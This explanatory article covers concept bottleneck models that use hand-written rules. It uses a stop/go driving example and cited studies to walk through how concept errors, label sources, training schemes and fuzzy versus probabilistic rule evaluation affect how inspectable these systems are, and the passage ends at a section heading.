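# Concept bottlenecks with hand-written rules: how they make learned systems inspectable, and what concept errors do to that

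## Background: deciding in two steps, first concepts and then rules

A concept bottleneck with hand-written rules is a machine-learning system that reaches a decision in two steps. A neural network first estimates a short list of properties that people have named, such as whether an image shows a red light. Rules written by people then compute the decision from that list alone. The design draws on two lines of research, one from computer vision and one from logic programming. It is appealing because a person can read the list and the rules to see how the system reached its decision. How useful this is depends heavily on whether the network estimates the properties correctly.

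### One image, three concepts, one rule

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified version of a driving task called BDD-OIA as an example. The input is a single image from a dashboard camera, and the decision is stop or go. The system first determines three yes-or-no properties, which are whether there is a green light, whether there is a red light, and whether there is a pedestrian. It then applies the rule, which is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

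For one image, the network might output 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. The crudest way to apply the rule is to count every concept above 0.5 as true. Red light is then true, the other two are false, and the rule gives "stop".

The work is split this way because anyone who can drive can write the rule, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A network can learn to recognise pedestrians from examples.

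A *concept* is a human-named property of the input that serves as an intermediate variable. The *concept classifier*, which many papers call a concept extractor, is the neural network that estimates the concepts from the raw input. The *rule layer* is the explicit logic that maps concepts to a decision. Three concepts have eight possible combinations, of which six lead to "stop" and two to "go", so a reader can list every decision this rule layer can make. The network also estimates green light, but the rule doesn't use it, so its value never affects the decision.

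The *decision record*, which can be inspected afterwards, consists of the concept values and the rules that fired. For the image above, it would contain the three numbers, the conclusion that red light was true, and the decision to stop for that reason. Some systems process video and express their rules as an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Their decision records also include the states the automaton passed through.

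The word "bottleneck" refers to the restriction that the second step can use only the concept values, not the image itself. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the system as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the paper that gave the family its name. The function g turns the input x into k concept values, here three, and f turns those values into the decision.

The rules can't respond to anything the concepts leave out. If the car comes to a stop sign at an empty junction, all three concepts are false and the car drives on, however clearly the sign appears in the image. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, states the underlying assumption in statistical terms: once the concepts are known, the input must hold no further information about the right answer. Three concepts are too few to satisfy that assumption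 in real traffic.

### Three ways to count errors

This section distinguishes three kinds of accuracy. *Per-concept accuracy* is the share of individual concept values that are correct. *Exact-match concept accuracy* is the share of inputs for which every concept value is correct. *Task accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. Four invented images show how much these can differ.

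| What the image shows | Concepts the classifier marks as true | Wrong values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, no pedestrian | Red light | 0 of 3 | Stop (correct) |
| Green light, pedestrian crossing | Green light, red light | 2 of 3 | Stop (correct) |
| Green light, empty road | None | 1 of 3 | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian, no traffic light | None | 1 of 3 | Go (wrong) |

Eight of the twelve concept values are correct, so per-concept accuracy is 67 percent. Exact-match accuracy is 25 percent, because only the first image has no error. Task accuracy is 75 percent, the highest of the three, which looks odd given that the rule computes every decision from these same faulty values. In the third image the error falls on green light, which the rule does not use. In the second the classifier takes a pedestrian for a red light, and either one means stop. (When training settles on a mix-up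 of that sort as a habit, the literature speaks of a reasoning shortcut.)

The gap between the first two measures grows with the length of the concept list. Koh and colleagues report concept accuracy as an average over single concepts. In one of their experiments, which identifies bird species from photographs using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, the average concept error was a little over 3 percent, or between three and four wrong values per photograph on average. The exact-match figure can't be calculated from this average, because it also depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few photographs or spread over all of them.

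### Neighbouring designs

The obvious alternative is an end-to-end network, which goes straight from pixels to "stop" or "go". It computes many internal values, but nobody has matched them to named concepts. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist working with a model that grades knee arthritis. She may want to know whether the model found the joint space too narrow, or whether its grade would change if she told it about a bone spur. An end-to-end network has no labeled value for either concept that she could read or change.

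Adding concepts or rules to such a network does not necessarily produce a bottleneck. A network can output the concepts and the decision separately, in which case correcting a concept does not change the decision. Rules can also be applied only during training. The Semantic Loss, one of the methods that Marconato and colleagues review, penalizes outputs that violate the rule while the network learns. The trained network then makes decisions without applying the rule, so its answers are not guaranteed to obey it.

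Another approach leaves the end-to-end network as it is and fits an explanation to it afterwards. For example, concept activation vectors are directions in a network's internal space that correspond to a concept such as "red light". Knab and colleagues stress that such tools analyse a finished model and don't constrain how it computes its answer. They also work only if the network has learned the concept in a recoverable form. Koh and colleagues tested this on a standard bird classifier by fitting simple linear read-outs, or probes, to its internal values. The probes got 9.3 percent of concept values wrong, against 3.1 to 3.4 percent for networks trained with a bottleneck. The standard classifier therefore contained much of the concept information, though in a form that was harder to read out, and a more elaborate probe might have recovered more of it.

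The closest alternative to hand-written rules is to learn the second step as well, as most concept bottleneck models do. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes the usual choice as a sparse linear layer, which gives each concept a weight for each possible answer and sets most weights to zero. A reader can inspect the weights to see how much each concept contributed, but the weights come from the training data. In the driving example, if few training images showed a pedestrian crossing on green, a learned layer might give green light enough weight towards "go" to outweigh the pedestrian. This cannot happen with the hand-written rule, because someone decided in advance that a pedestrian is sufficient reason to stop.

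Hand-written rules are uncommon in this literature. Knab and colleagues find that linear layers are by far the most popular second step, and their table of surveyed models lists only six that use symbolic rules instead. Symbolic rules can be written by hand or learned from data.

### The attribute classifiers of 2009

Computer vision researchers used the two-step approach well before it was called a concept bottleneck. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as age group, eyeglasses or a receding hairline. They then trained another classifier to compare the trait lists from two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Online workers supplied the labels, with over 125,000 confirmed judgements in a month for less than $5,000.

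The individual trait classifiers ranged in accuracy from 64 percent for wavy hair to over 95 percent for smiling. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, then a hard benchmark of news-style photographs, the traits alone reached 83.62 percent. Adding a second set of classifiers, which measured resemblance to parts of particular people's faces, raised accuracy to 85.29 percent and cut the previous best error rate by almost a third. Named traits were the most accurate method available at the time, so using them did not require giving up accuracy.

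*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used the same structure for a different purpose, to recognise animals for which there were no training images. The system learned from other images to detect attributes such as shape and colour, and people described each new animal in terms of those attributes. The dataset covered 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes in over 30,000 images. The table linking animals to attributes goes back to a 1991 psychology paper, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the documentation that ISTA, an Austrian research institute, keeps with the images. Because people fixed the link between attributes and animals in advance, this work is closer to hand-written rules than that of Kumar and colleagues, whose final classifier was learned.

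End-to-end networks then overtook both. On the same face benchmark, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, reached 99.63 percent with a network that maps a face directly to 128 bytes, none of which stands for a named trait. People score 99.20 percent on that test, as measured by Kumar and colleagues. Some of the gap between FaceNet and the systems that use named traits comes from training data. DeepFace, another network, scored 97.35 percent. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) puts its training set at 4 million images and FaceNet's at 200 million. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using named traits and how much is gained from a vastly larger training set. Koh and colleagues write that the episode nonetheless left a perception that using concepts meant giving up accuracy.

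### The revival of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested that perception with modern networks. They took an ordinary network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and trained those units to match concept labels. They tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a four-level severity grade, and on 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species.

On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on the severity scale, slightly lower than the standard network's 0.441. On the bird photographs, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the standard network. Bottleneck models trained in two other ways misidentified about 24 percent.

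The x-ray result is probably more informative than the bird result. To remove noise from the bird data, the researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A correct list of 112 attributes therefore largely identifies the species by itself. In the x-ray data, two knees with the same grade could have different concept labels.

Concept bottleneck models drew attention less for their accuracy than for letting people change a concept value by hand and see how the decision changed. Knab and colleagues' survey includes two papers from 2020 and fifty from 2025. In nearly all of this work, the second step was still learned, as in Koh and colleagues' own models, which used a linear layer for the birds and a small neural network for the knees.

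### The neurosymbolic line

Meanwhile, researchers in neurosymbolic AI were working towards a similar structure. They were trying to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses logic and explicit rules. Much of the older work tried to imitate logical reasoning inside a network. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, instead started from ProbLog, an existing logic programming language in which each fact carries a probability, and let neural networks supply some of the probabilities. They call a fact whose probability comes from a network a neural predicate.

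In their standard example, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the output is the sum of the digits. A person writes the rule that the sum of two images is the sum of the digits they show, so the network only has to learn which digit an image shows. Training uses labels only for the sums, not for single digits, and the error in the sum passes back through the rule to adjust the network.

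DeepProbLog learned this task faster and ended up more accurate than a conventional network that treated the 19 possible sums as 19 categories. With a small change to the program, it could also add multi-digit numbers after training on single digits, though accuracy fell somewhat because each extra digit could be misread. The conventional network could not handle the longer numbers.

Manhaeve and colleagues had a different motive from that of the concept bottleneck papers. They wanted to join perception to reasoning and use background knowledge, and they present the result as a gain in capability. They describe the neural predicate as an interface between logic and network, "with both sides treating the other as a black box". The digits in the middle happen to have names because the program has to refer to them.

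### One structure

The driving and addition examples share the same two steps. A network maps the input to named intermediate values, and a rule maps those values to the answer. Koh and colleagues already counted a system for answering questions about images among the recent bottleneck models, and neurosymbolic researchers also count it as an example of their approach.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) makes the correspondence between concept bottleneck models and neurosymbolic models exact by treating every model of either kind as a pair of functions, one from inputs to concepts and one from concepts to answers. Supplying a rule in advance then means fixing the second function instead of learning it. Knab and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the symbolic interface of a neurosymbolic system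 and the second step as its reasoning module. They find the boundary between the two fields increasingly blurred, as some recent bottleneck models use logic for the second step.

The two lines of work still differ in what people typically provide. In the tradition of Koh and colleagues, people label the concepts and the model learns the second step from data. In the tradition of DeepProbLog, people write the rules and usually leave the concepts unlabelled because, as Marconato and colleagues point out, labelling every concept is expensive. A designer who can afford the labels can provide both. In the driving example, a person would have to mark every light and every pedestrian in the training images, as well as record whether the car should have stopped.

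## How the concept classifier is built and trained

After people mark every light and pedestrian in the training images, the concept classifier learns from those marks much as any image network learns from its labels. Koh and colleagues start with a network that already recognises everyday objects and train it further on the images for the task. Each training example consists of the input x, the correct concept values c and the correct answer y. The system computes f(g(x)), so training has two functions to fit, and how it fits them affects what the concepts mean.

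### Three training schemes

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as an output moves away from its label. In the table, L_C is the loss summed over all concepts, and L_Y is the loss on the final answer.

| Scheme | What g minimises | What f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), after g is finished |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | The same sum, at the same time |

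In the independent scheme, f learns from correct concept values and receives the classifier's estimates only once the system is in use. Suppose the classifier in the driving example gives low scores to pedestrians at dusk. An independently trained f can't correct for this, because it never saw those scores in training. A sequentially trained f learns from the classifier's own output, so it may learn to stop the car when the pedestrian score is only 0.3. Training f this way still can't change the concepts, because g is already trained and fixed.

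Joint training lifts that restriction. The error in the final answer passes back into g, so the concepts can shift whenever the improvement in answers outweighs the added concept loss. For example, the "red light" unit might start responding to the brake lights of the car in front, which also predict stopping. Extra information of this kind is called leakage. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes such a shift. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme.

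Koh and colleagues' results from 2020 are still the usual baseline:

| Scheme | X-ray severity error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | – | 0.175 | – |

The bird figures are error rates. The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, measured in points on a 0 to 3 scale for severity and in units of each concept's own spread for the concepts. On x-rays, the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data.

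Joint training closed most of the gap on the birds, apparently without harming the concepts. But the researchers had tuned λ to give the best answers while keeping concept accuracy high. On the x-rays, a much smaller λ produced concepts so poorly aligned that replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found a much larger effect on the same bird photographs, the CUB dataset. In their system, each concept score depended on one small patch of the image. Adding the species loss to training cut concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent, while the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43 to 55 percent.

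Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best answers, independent training gives the best concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. The 2020 figures match this summary only loosely. Independent and sequential training fit g in exactly the same way, so any difference between their concept errors is due to chance, and the sequential model tied for the best grade predictions on the x-rays.

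### What remains when people write the rules

With hand-written rules as f, only the concept classifier g needs training, so independent and sequential training are the same. A designer can train g on concept labels and attach the rules afterwards, or train g through the rules using only final labels, as DeepProbLog does when it learns to recognize digits from their sums. With some concept labels, the designer can also combine the two losses, which amounts to joint training with f fixed.

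Training the classifier on concept labels and writing the rules by hand most resembles the independent scheme, where f also takes no account of the classifier's mistakes. Comparing independent with sequential training therefore gives a rough estimate of how much error increases when the second step can't adapt to those mistakes. The increase was 0.017 on the severity scale for the x-rays, and there was no increase for the birds. This is encouraging for hand-written rules, but Koh and colleagues fitted f to data, and a person may write a wrong rule that fitting would have corrected.

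Training through the rules requires no concept labels but gives the classifier much less information. In the driving example, the label "go" implies that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, but "stop" could mean a pedestrian, a red light or both. The green light concept gets no training signal because the rule doesn't use it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* warns that final labels alone may not stop concepts from drifting, even radically, from their intended meaning.

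### Experts, crowdworkers and majority votes

Knab and colleagues separate choosing concepts and their meanings from detecting those concepts in data. A person who writes rules has already made that choice, since the rules name the concepts. Detection still depends on whoever or whatever supplied the labels, and "concept accuracy" always means agreement with those labels.

Radiologists labeled the knee x-rays. Two of them graded the overall severity of each knee, with a procedure for settling important disagreements, but most of the individual concepts had only one reader. Patients who never showed clear arthritis in either knee had no reading for most concepts, so the researchers filled in zeros, assuming the features were absent. The zeros are probably right in most cases, but nobody checked them. The researchers also dropped eight of the eighteen concepts because almost no x-ray showed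 them. Concept accuracy here mostly measures agreement with one radiologist, and for the healthier patients it partly measures agreement with the assumed zeros.

Each bird photograph was labeled by one crowdworker with no particular knowledge of birds. Where one worker marked a belly as red, another might choose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues settled such differences by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. Koh and colleagues then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112.

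Taking a majority vote within each species made the labels more consistent, but they no longer describe the individual photograph. A bird facing the camera is labeled with the tail pattern of its species even though its tail is hidden. Females and young birds are labeled with the plumage of the majority. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on only about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to labels that workers had marked as certain raised this to just 84 percent. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw the attribute in the photograph and the vote removed it.

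A classifier that reproduced exactly what the workers saw would therefore score about 82 percent against the voted labels. Koh and colleagues' classifiers scored almost 97 percent. To score that high, a network must recognise something about the species and fill in the attributes that go with it. A network that identified every species correctly could even reach 100 percent by looking up the attributes in a table, without detecting any of them in the photograph. In Saralajew and colleagues' experiments, a standard bottleneck model reached about 95 percent concept accuracy when trained and tested on the voted labels, and about 80 percent with the original per-photograph labels.

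The patch-based system made it possible to check which part of the bird produced each score. After training on voted labels, scores for head attributes peaked near the head 80 percent of the time, but those for body attributes peaked near the body only 18 percent of the time. The network was mostly using the head, which identifies the species well, to score attributes of the wings and tail. Training on per-photograph labels gave 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body, which is more balanced but still not good.

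Some of the disagreement is surely the workers' fault, since they sometimes marked body features in photographs that show only a head. Per-photograph labels are also much less useful for naming the species. Classifiers given only these labels, without the image, got at most 37.5 percent of species right. Voted labels are still more worrying for a system with written rules, because the decision record might list a striped wing as the reason for an identification when the wing is out of view and the network had really recognised the head.

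### Labels from vision-language models

Since expert labels are scarce, many recent systems get concept labels from vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images paired with text. CLIP, the most common choice, places images and phrases in a shared space, so a photograph's closeness to the phrase "a red light" can serve as a concept score. Grounding DINO instead draws boxes around the objects in an image that match a phrase. Researchers usually call a system label-free if such scores replace human concept labels.

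A language model can also choose the concepts. Moreau and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet for concepts that would separate categories of news article, then scored each article and its picture by their similarity to the concept names. The resulting system classified 98.1 percent of articles correctly, compared with 98.5 percent for a network without a bottleneck. However, its concept error measures distance from the similarity scores, which no person had confirmed.

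*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) tested these systems against human labels. Only about a fifth of the bird labels are positive, so a classifier that marked every attribute absent would have a per-concept accuracy of around 80 percent. The paper therefore reports F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives such a classifier much less credit. A bottleneck model trained with human labels for every image scored 0.86 on the bird concepts, compared with 0.79 for a system trained on Grounding DINO's labels and 0.56 and 0.48 for two systems based on CLIP similarity.

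LF-CBM, the weakest of these, scored a photograph with an attribute higher than one without it only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Yet its F1 score for species was 0.67, almost the same as the 0.69 of the model trained on human labels. Its second step had evidently learned to predict species from scores that had little to do with the attributes they were named after. A hand-written rule would have used those scores as if they measured the named attributes.

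A small number of human labels repairs much of this. Debole and colleagues labelled 340 images, 7 percent of the bird training set, and used a statistical method called a Gaussian process to infer the concepts of a new image from labelled images close to it in the vision-language model's space. Concept F1 rose to between 0.82 and 0.89, depending on the underlying model. On medical images of skin lesions, where the three label-free systems all scored 0.42, the same number of labels gave 0.66 to 0.67. Labelling a few hundred images seems like modest extra work for anyone who has already written rules by hand.

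### How much wrong labels cost

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of label noise by flipping each concept label at random with a fixed probability. On the bird data, flipping 10 percent of labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. With 40 percent flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3 to 4.0 percent and concept accuracy from 96.5 to 85.4 percent. Marking every concept absent would give a concept accuracy of about 80 percent, so 85.4 percent is only slightly better than that baseline.

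Noise harmed some concepts much more than others. About 23 percent of concepts lost more accuracy than average. At the highest noise level, accuracy in this group was only 40 percent, while accuracy for the other concepts stayed near 99 percent. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the decision were all in the more affected group. On a dataset of animals, which has fewer classes, 40 percent noise reduced task accuracy from 86 to 42 percent.

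Part of this loss would not affect a system with hand-written rules. When Park and colleagues fed correct concept values into the second step of the model trained with 40 percent noise, it identified only 53.1 percent of birds, compared with 99.8 percent for a model trained on clean labels. The noise had corrupted the second step's learned weights as well as the concept classifier. Hand-written rules have no learned weights, though they would still receive wrong concept values from the classifier.

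Concept labels can also be wrong when annotators are careful. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that standard training crops images at random, which can remove the beak but leave the label for its colour. They report that mislabelled concepts can reduce performance by up to 25 percent. Their training method samples concept values from the classifier's current predictions and updates the network only where these differ from the labels, which makes the updates smaller on average and less sensitive to errors. It did better than the usual loss on three datasets, with and without added noise. Park and colleagues used a different method, which favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. It raised species accuracy by almost five percentage points with clean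 bird labels, but only from 4.0 to 5.0 percent with 40 percent noise.

### Post-hoc models, and concepts learned somewhere else

Post-hoc concept models leave an existing network unchanged and train only a light layer that converts its internal values into concept scores, and a classifier that uses those scores. If both steps are linear, they are equivalent to a single linear step, so the pair can behave like a classifier attached directly to the network, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. The researchers replaced the concept names with random strings such as "yeoxs" and still got over 85 percent accuracy on a set of 100 everyday image categories. They recommend adding a non-linear step before the concept scores.

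In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (June 2026), Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues ask whether concepts learned from other data keep their meaning on the task itself. They call a concept layer faithful if it has the lowest achievable expected error on the task's true concepts. They measure this on synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the correct concepts are known. They then compare a learned second step with a fixed one that applies the correct rule, as a hand-written rule would.

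| Labels used to train the concept layer | Concept accuracy on the task | Decisions, learned second step | Decisions, fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels with 25 percent random errors, task images | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP labels, task images | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO labels, task images | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

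The learned second step was nearly perfect in every row because it could use any concept scores that differed consistently between objects. The fixed rule needed each score to measure the concept it was named after. In the second row, the layer had learned "striped" and the other concepts from abstract patterns and got 98 percent of them right on new patterns, but that accuracy did not transfer to the objects. Grounding DINO's labels gave 85 percent concept accuracy but almost no correct decisions. It often failed to detect the shapes, which lowered per-concept accuracy only slightly because most concepts are absent from any one image.

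A fixed rule makes concept errors easier to diagnose because they show up as bad decisions, whereas a learned second step would hide them. This applies when the concept classifier g learns from concept labels. If g learns through the rule instead, its concepts can adapt to the rule as well.

The third row seems to contradict Park and colleagues, who found that far less noise did serious damage. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random errors largely cancel out in training, whereas systematic ones, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, do not. The results probably differ because Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted one light layer to simple shapes, while Park and colleagues trained a whole network on a few thousand photographs, and a large network has far more capacity to memorise wrong labels. Neither study tests this explanation. Labels from vision-language models are a harder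 case than labels with random errors, because their errors are systematic.

A designer without concept labels for the task can still get some warning that the concepts will transfer poorly. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the auxiliary images from the task images. The more easily it could do so, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9 across their synthetic datasets. They also checked for systematic label errors by measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the network's internal values. By that measure alone, Grounding DINO was the best source of labels, but its labels led to the worst decisions. The check therefore also has to account for the size of the errors, and measuring either the correlation or the size requires some correct labels.

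A concept classifier trained on good labels can still fail when conditions change. Koh and colleagues pasted their birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of place during training and reshuffling the pairs for the test. Concept error roughly doubled, to about 7 percent. Species error reached 48 to 50 percent, well below the standard network's 63 percent.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the classifier's confidence is justified, which matters when rules use its scores as probabilities. Debole and colleagues measured calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, using an error score where zero is perfect. On the bird data, the model trained on all the human labels scored 0.32, and the Gaussian process with 340 labelled images scored 0.02.

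## How rules compute a decision from uncertain concepts

The concept classifier outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but a rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" takes only true or false as inputs. If the pedestrian score is 0.6 and the red light score is 0.5, the designer has to choose how the rule uses them. Some systems round the scores to true or false. Others replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic, or treat the scores as probabilities and calculate the probability that the rule's condition holds. Marconato and colleagues note that these methods agree when the classifier is certain of every concept. When it is uncertain, they can disagree, and one of them can give different answers for two logically equivalent rules.

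### Rounding to true or false

With a cut-off of 0.5, as in the first driving example, thresholding marks the pedestrian as present and the red light (at exactly 0.5) as absent, so the rule gives "stop". Concept values passed to the rules as true or false are *hard* concepts, and those passed as numbers are *soft* concepts.

With hard concepts the rule runs exactly as written, so a reader can check any decision by hand. But rounding the scores discards the classifier's uncertainty. If both scores are 0.4, both concepts become false and the car drives on. Yet if the scores are accurate probabilities and the concepts are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the car should probably have stopped. Longer rules make this worse. If there are ten independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one is present is 65 percent, but thresholding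 sets all ten to false. A designer can lower the cut-off for dangerous concepts, but then has to choose a value for each one.

Rounding also blocks training through the rule. Raising a score from 0.61 to 0.62 doesn't change the output, so the error in the final decision can't be used to work out which way to adjust the network. This doesn't matter if the classifier learns from concept labels. If it has only final labels, it can be trained by abductive learning. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, the system looks for the list of concept values that is closest to the classifier's output and gives the correct decision, then trains the classifier on that list as if a person had supplied it. For an image labelled "stop" in which the classifier found nothing, adding a pedestrian and adding a red light are equally small changes. Which one the classifier learns depends on how the designer measures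 closeness.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic allows every degree of truth between 0 and 1 and gives each connective a formula. In the most common version, called product logic, the formulas are:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = xy
- x or y = x + y − xy

The stop rule then has the value 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The formula for "or" follows from those for "not" and "and", since "x or y" means that x and y are not both false. Calculating it that way also gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Small changes in a score now produce small changes in the result, so the rule can pass training signals back to the network. Evaluating the rule takes only one small calculation for each connective.

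*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) lists two common alternatives to product logic's formula for "or". Gödel logic takes the larger of the two values, which gives 0.6 for the stop rule. Łukasiewicz logic adds them and caps the sum at 1, which gives 1.0. The same image and rule can therefore score 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, depending only on the formula.

Designers usually choose the logic that trains best. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compared the options on learning digits from their sums, with 10,000 training examples. Product logic classified 91.7 percent of digits correctly, Łukasiewicz 87.5 percent and Gödel 82.9 percent. Gödel logic is at a disadvantage here because its "and" takes the smaller of two values, and only that value receives a training signal. In Łukasiewicz logic,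 scores of 0.6 and 0.5 already give the stop rule its maximum value of 1.0, so training no longer improves the concepts even though both are in doubt.

The dissertation *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) found that mixing operators from different logics gave the best results, although many of the usual logical equivalences then no longer hold. That is reasonable when the goal is accuracy, but it is a poor choice if a person wants to read the rule.

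### Weighted model counting

The probabilistic method uses ordinary true-or-false logic and treats the concepts as uncertain. It lists every combination of concept values, works out the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Stop |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | Stop |
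| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | Go |

The three combinations that lead to "stop" add up to 0.80. This sum is the *weighted model count*, "model" being the logician's word for a combination of truth values that makes a formula true. For k concepts with scores p₁ to p_k, the formula is

P(condition holds) = Σ q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

where the sum runs over all combinations that satisfy the condition, and qᵢ is pᵢ if concept i is true in that combination and 1 − pᵢ if it is false. The system normally chooses the more probable decision. A cautious designer could instead let the car go only when the probability of "stop" is below, say, 0.05.

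Multiplying the scores requires the *independence assumption* that, given the image, whether one concept is true has no bearing on whether another is. This applies only to the uncertainty that remains about a particular image, so pedestrians can still cross more often at red lights in general. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes the concept probabilities in DeepProbLog as "fully factorized", which means the same thing.

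Without this assumption, scores of 0.6 and 0.5 don't determine the probability of "stop". If a red light could be present only when a pedestrian was too, the probability would be 0.6. If at least one of them had to be present, it would be 1.0. (These match the Gödel and Łukasiewicz values, respectively.) A network that scores each concept separately can't represent which case applies, so it also can't represent uncertainty about which of two concepts is present, such as whether a red shape is a light or a coat.

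### When the same rule gives two answers

Product logic and model counting both give 0.8 for the stop rule. They are certain to agree when the concepts are independent and each one appears only once in the rule, but not otherwise. Let a be the pedestrian and b the red light, with the same scores as before, and take the rule

(a and b) or (a and not b)

In ordinary logic this is equivalent to a. There is either a red light or no red light, so the rule reduces to stopping for a pedestrian. Model counting gives the same result, since the two halves have a probability of 0.3 each and add up to 0.6. Product logic also gives 0.3 for each half, but combines them as 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51. It subtracts 0.09 to avoid double-counting cases where both halves are true, but there are none here, because no image both has a red light and lacks one. The formula for "or" subtracts anyway because it uses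 only the two numbers, which don't show that the halves exclude each other.

| Method | a or b | (a and b) or (a and not b) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.5 | True | True |
| Fuzzy, product | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzy, Gödel | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fuzzy, Łukasiewicz | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Weighted model count | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Even a gap of 0.09 can change the decision. The product value of the long rule is a − a²b(1 − b), so it depends on the red light score b even though the red light is logically irrelevant. Suppose the pedestrian score a is 0.58 and the car stops when the rule's value is above 0.5. If the red light score is 1, the value is 0.58 and the car stops. If the red light score is 0.5, the value is just under 0.50 and the car drives on. Someone who correctly simplified the rule to "stop for a pedestrian" would wrongly predict that the car stops in the second case.

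*From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, makes the same point more generally: a statement's fuzzy degree can depend on how someone proved or defined it. With thresholding or model counting, a reader can replace a rule with any equivalent version, such as a simpler one, and still know what the system will do. With fuzzy logic, the exact wording matters, and the reader has to do the arithmetic. Writing the rule so that each concept appears once avoids the problem in product logic, but some rules, such as "exactly one of a and b", can't be written that way.

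The two methods also give a score different meanings. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) explains that fuzzy logic was developed for vagueness, whereas probabilistic logic deals with uncertainty. For example, a person with one foot on the road might be a pedestrian to degree 0.6, while a blurred shape that is probably a person but could be a post is a pedestrian with probability 0.6. Concept classification mostly involves the second kind of case, and the training labels are yes or no. This favours the probabilistic reading, as long as the scores are well calibrated. The main argument for fuzzy logic is practical. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that the number of combinations the probabilistic method has to consider grows very quickly as concepts are added.

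### Making the count fast

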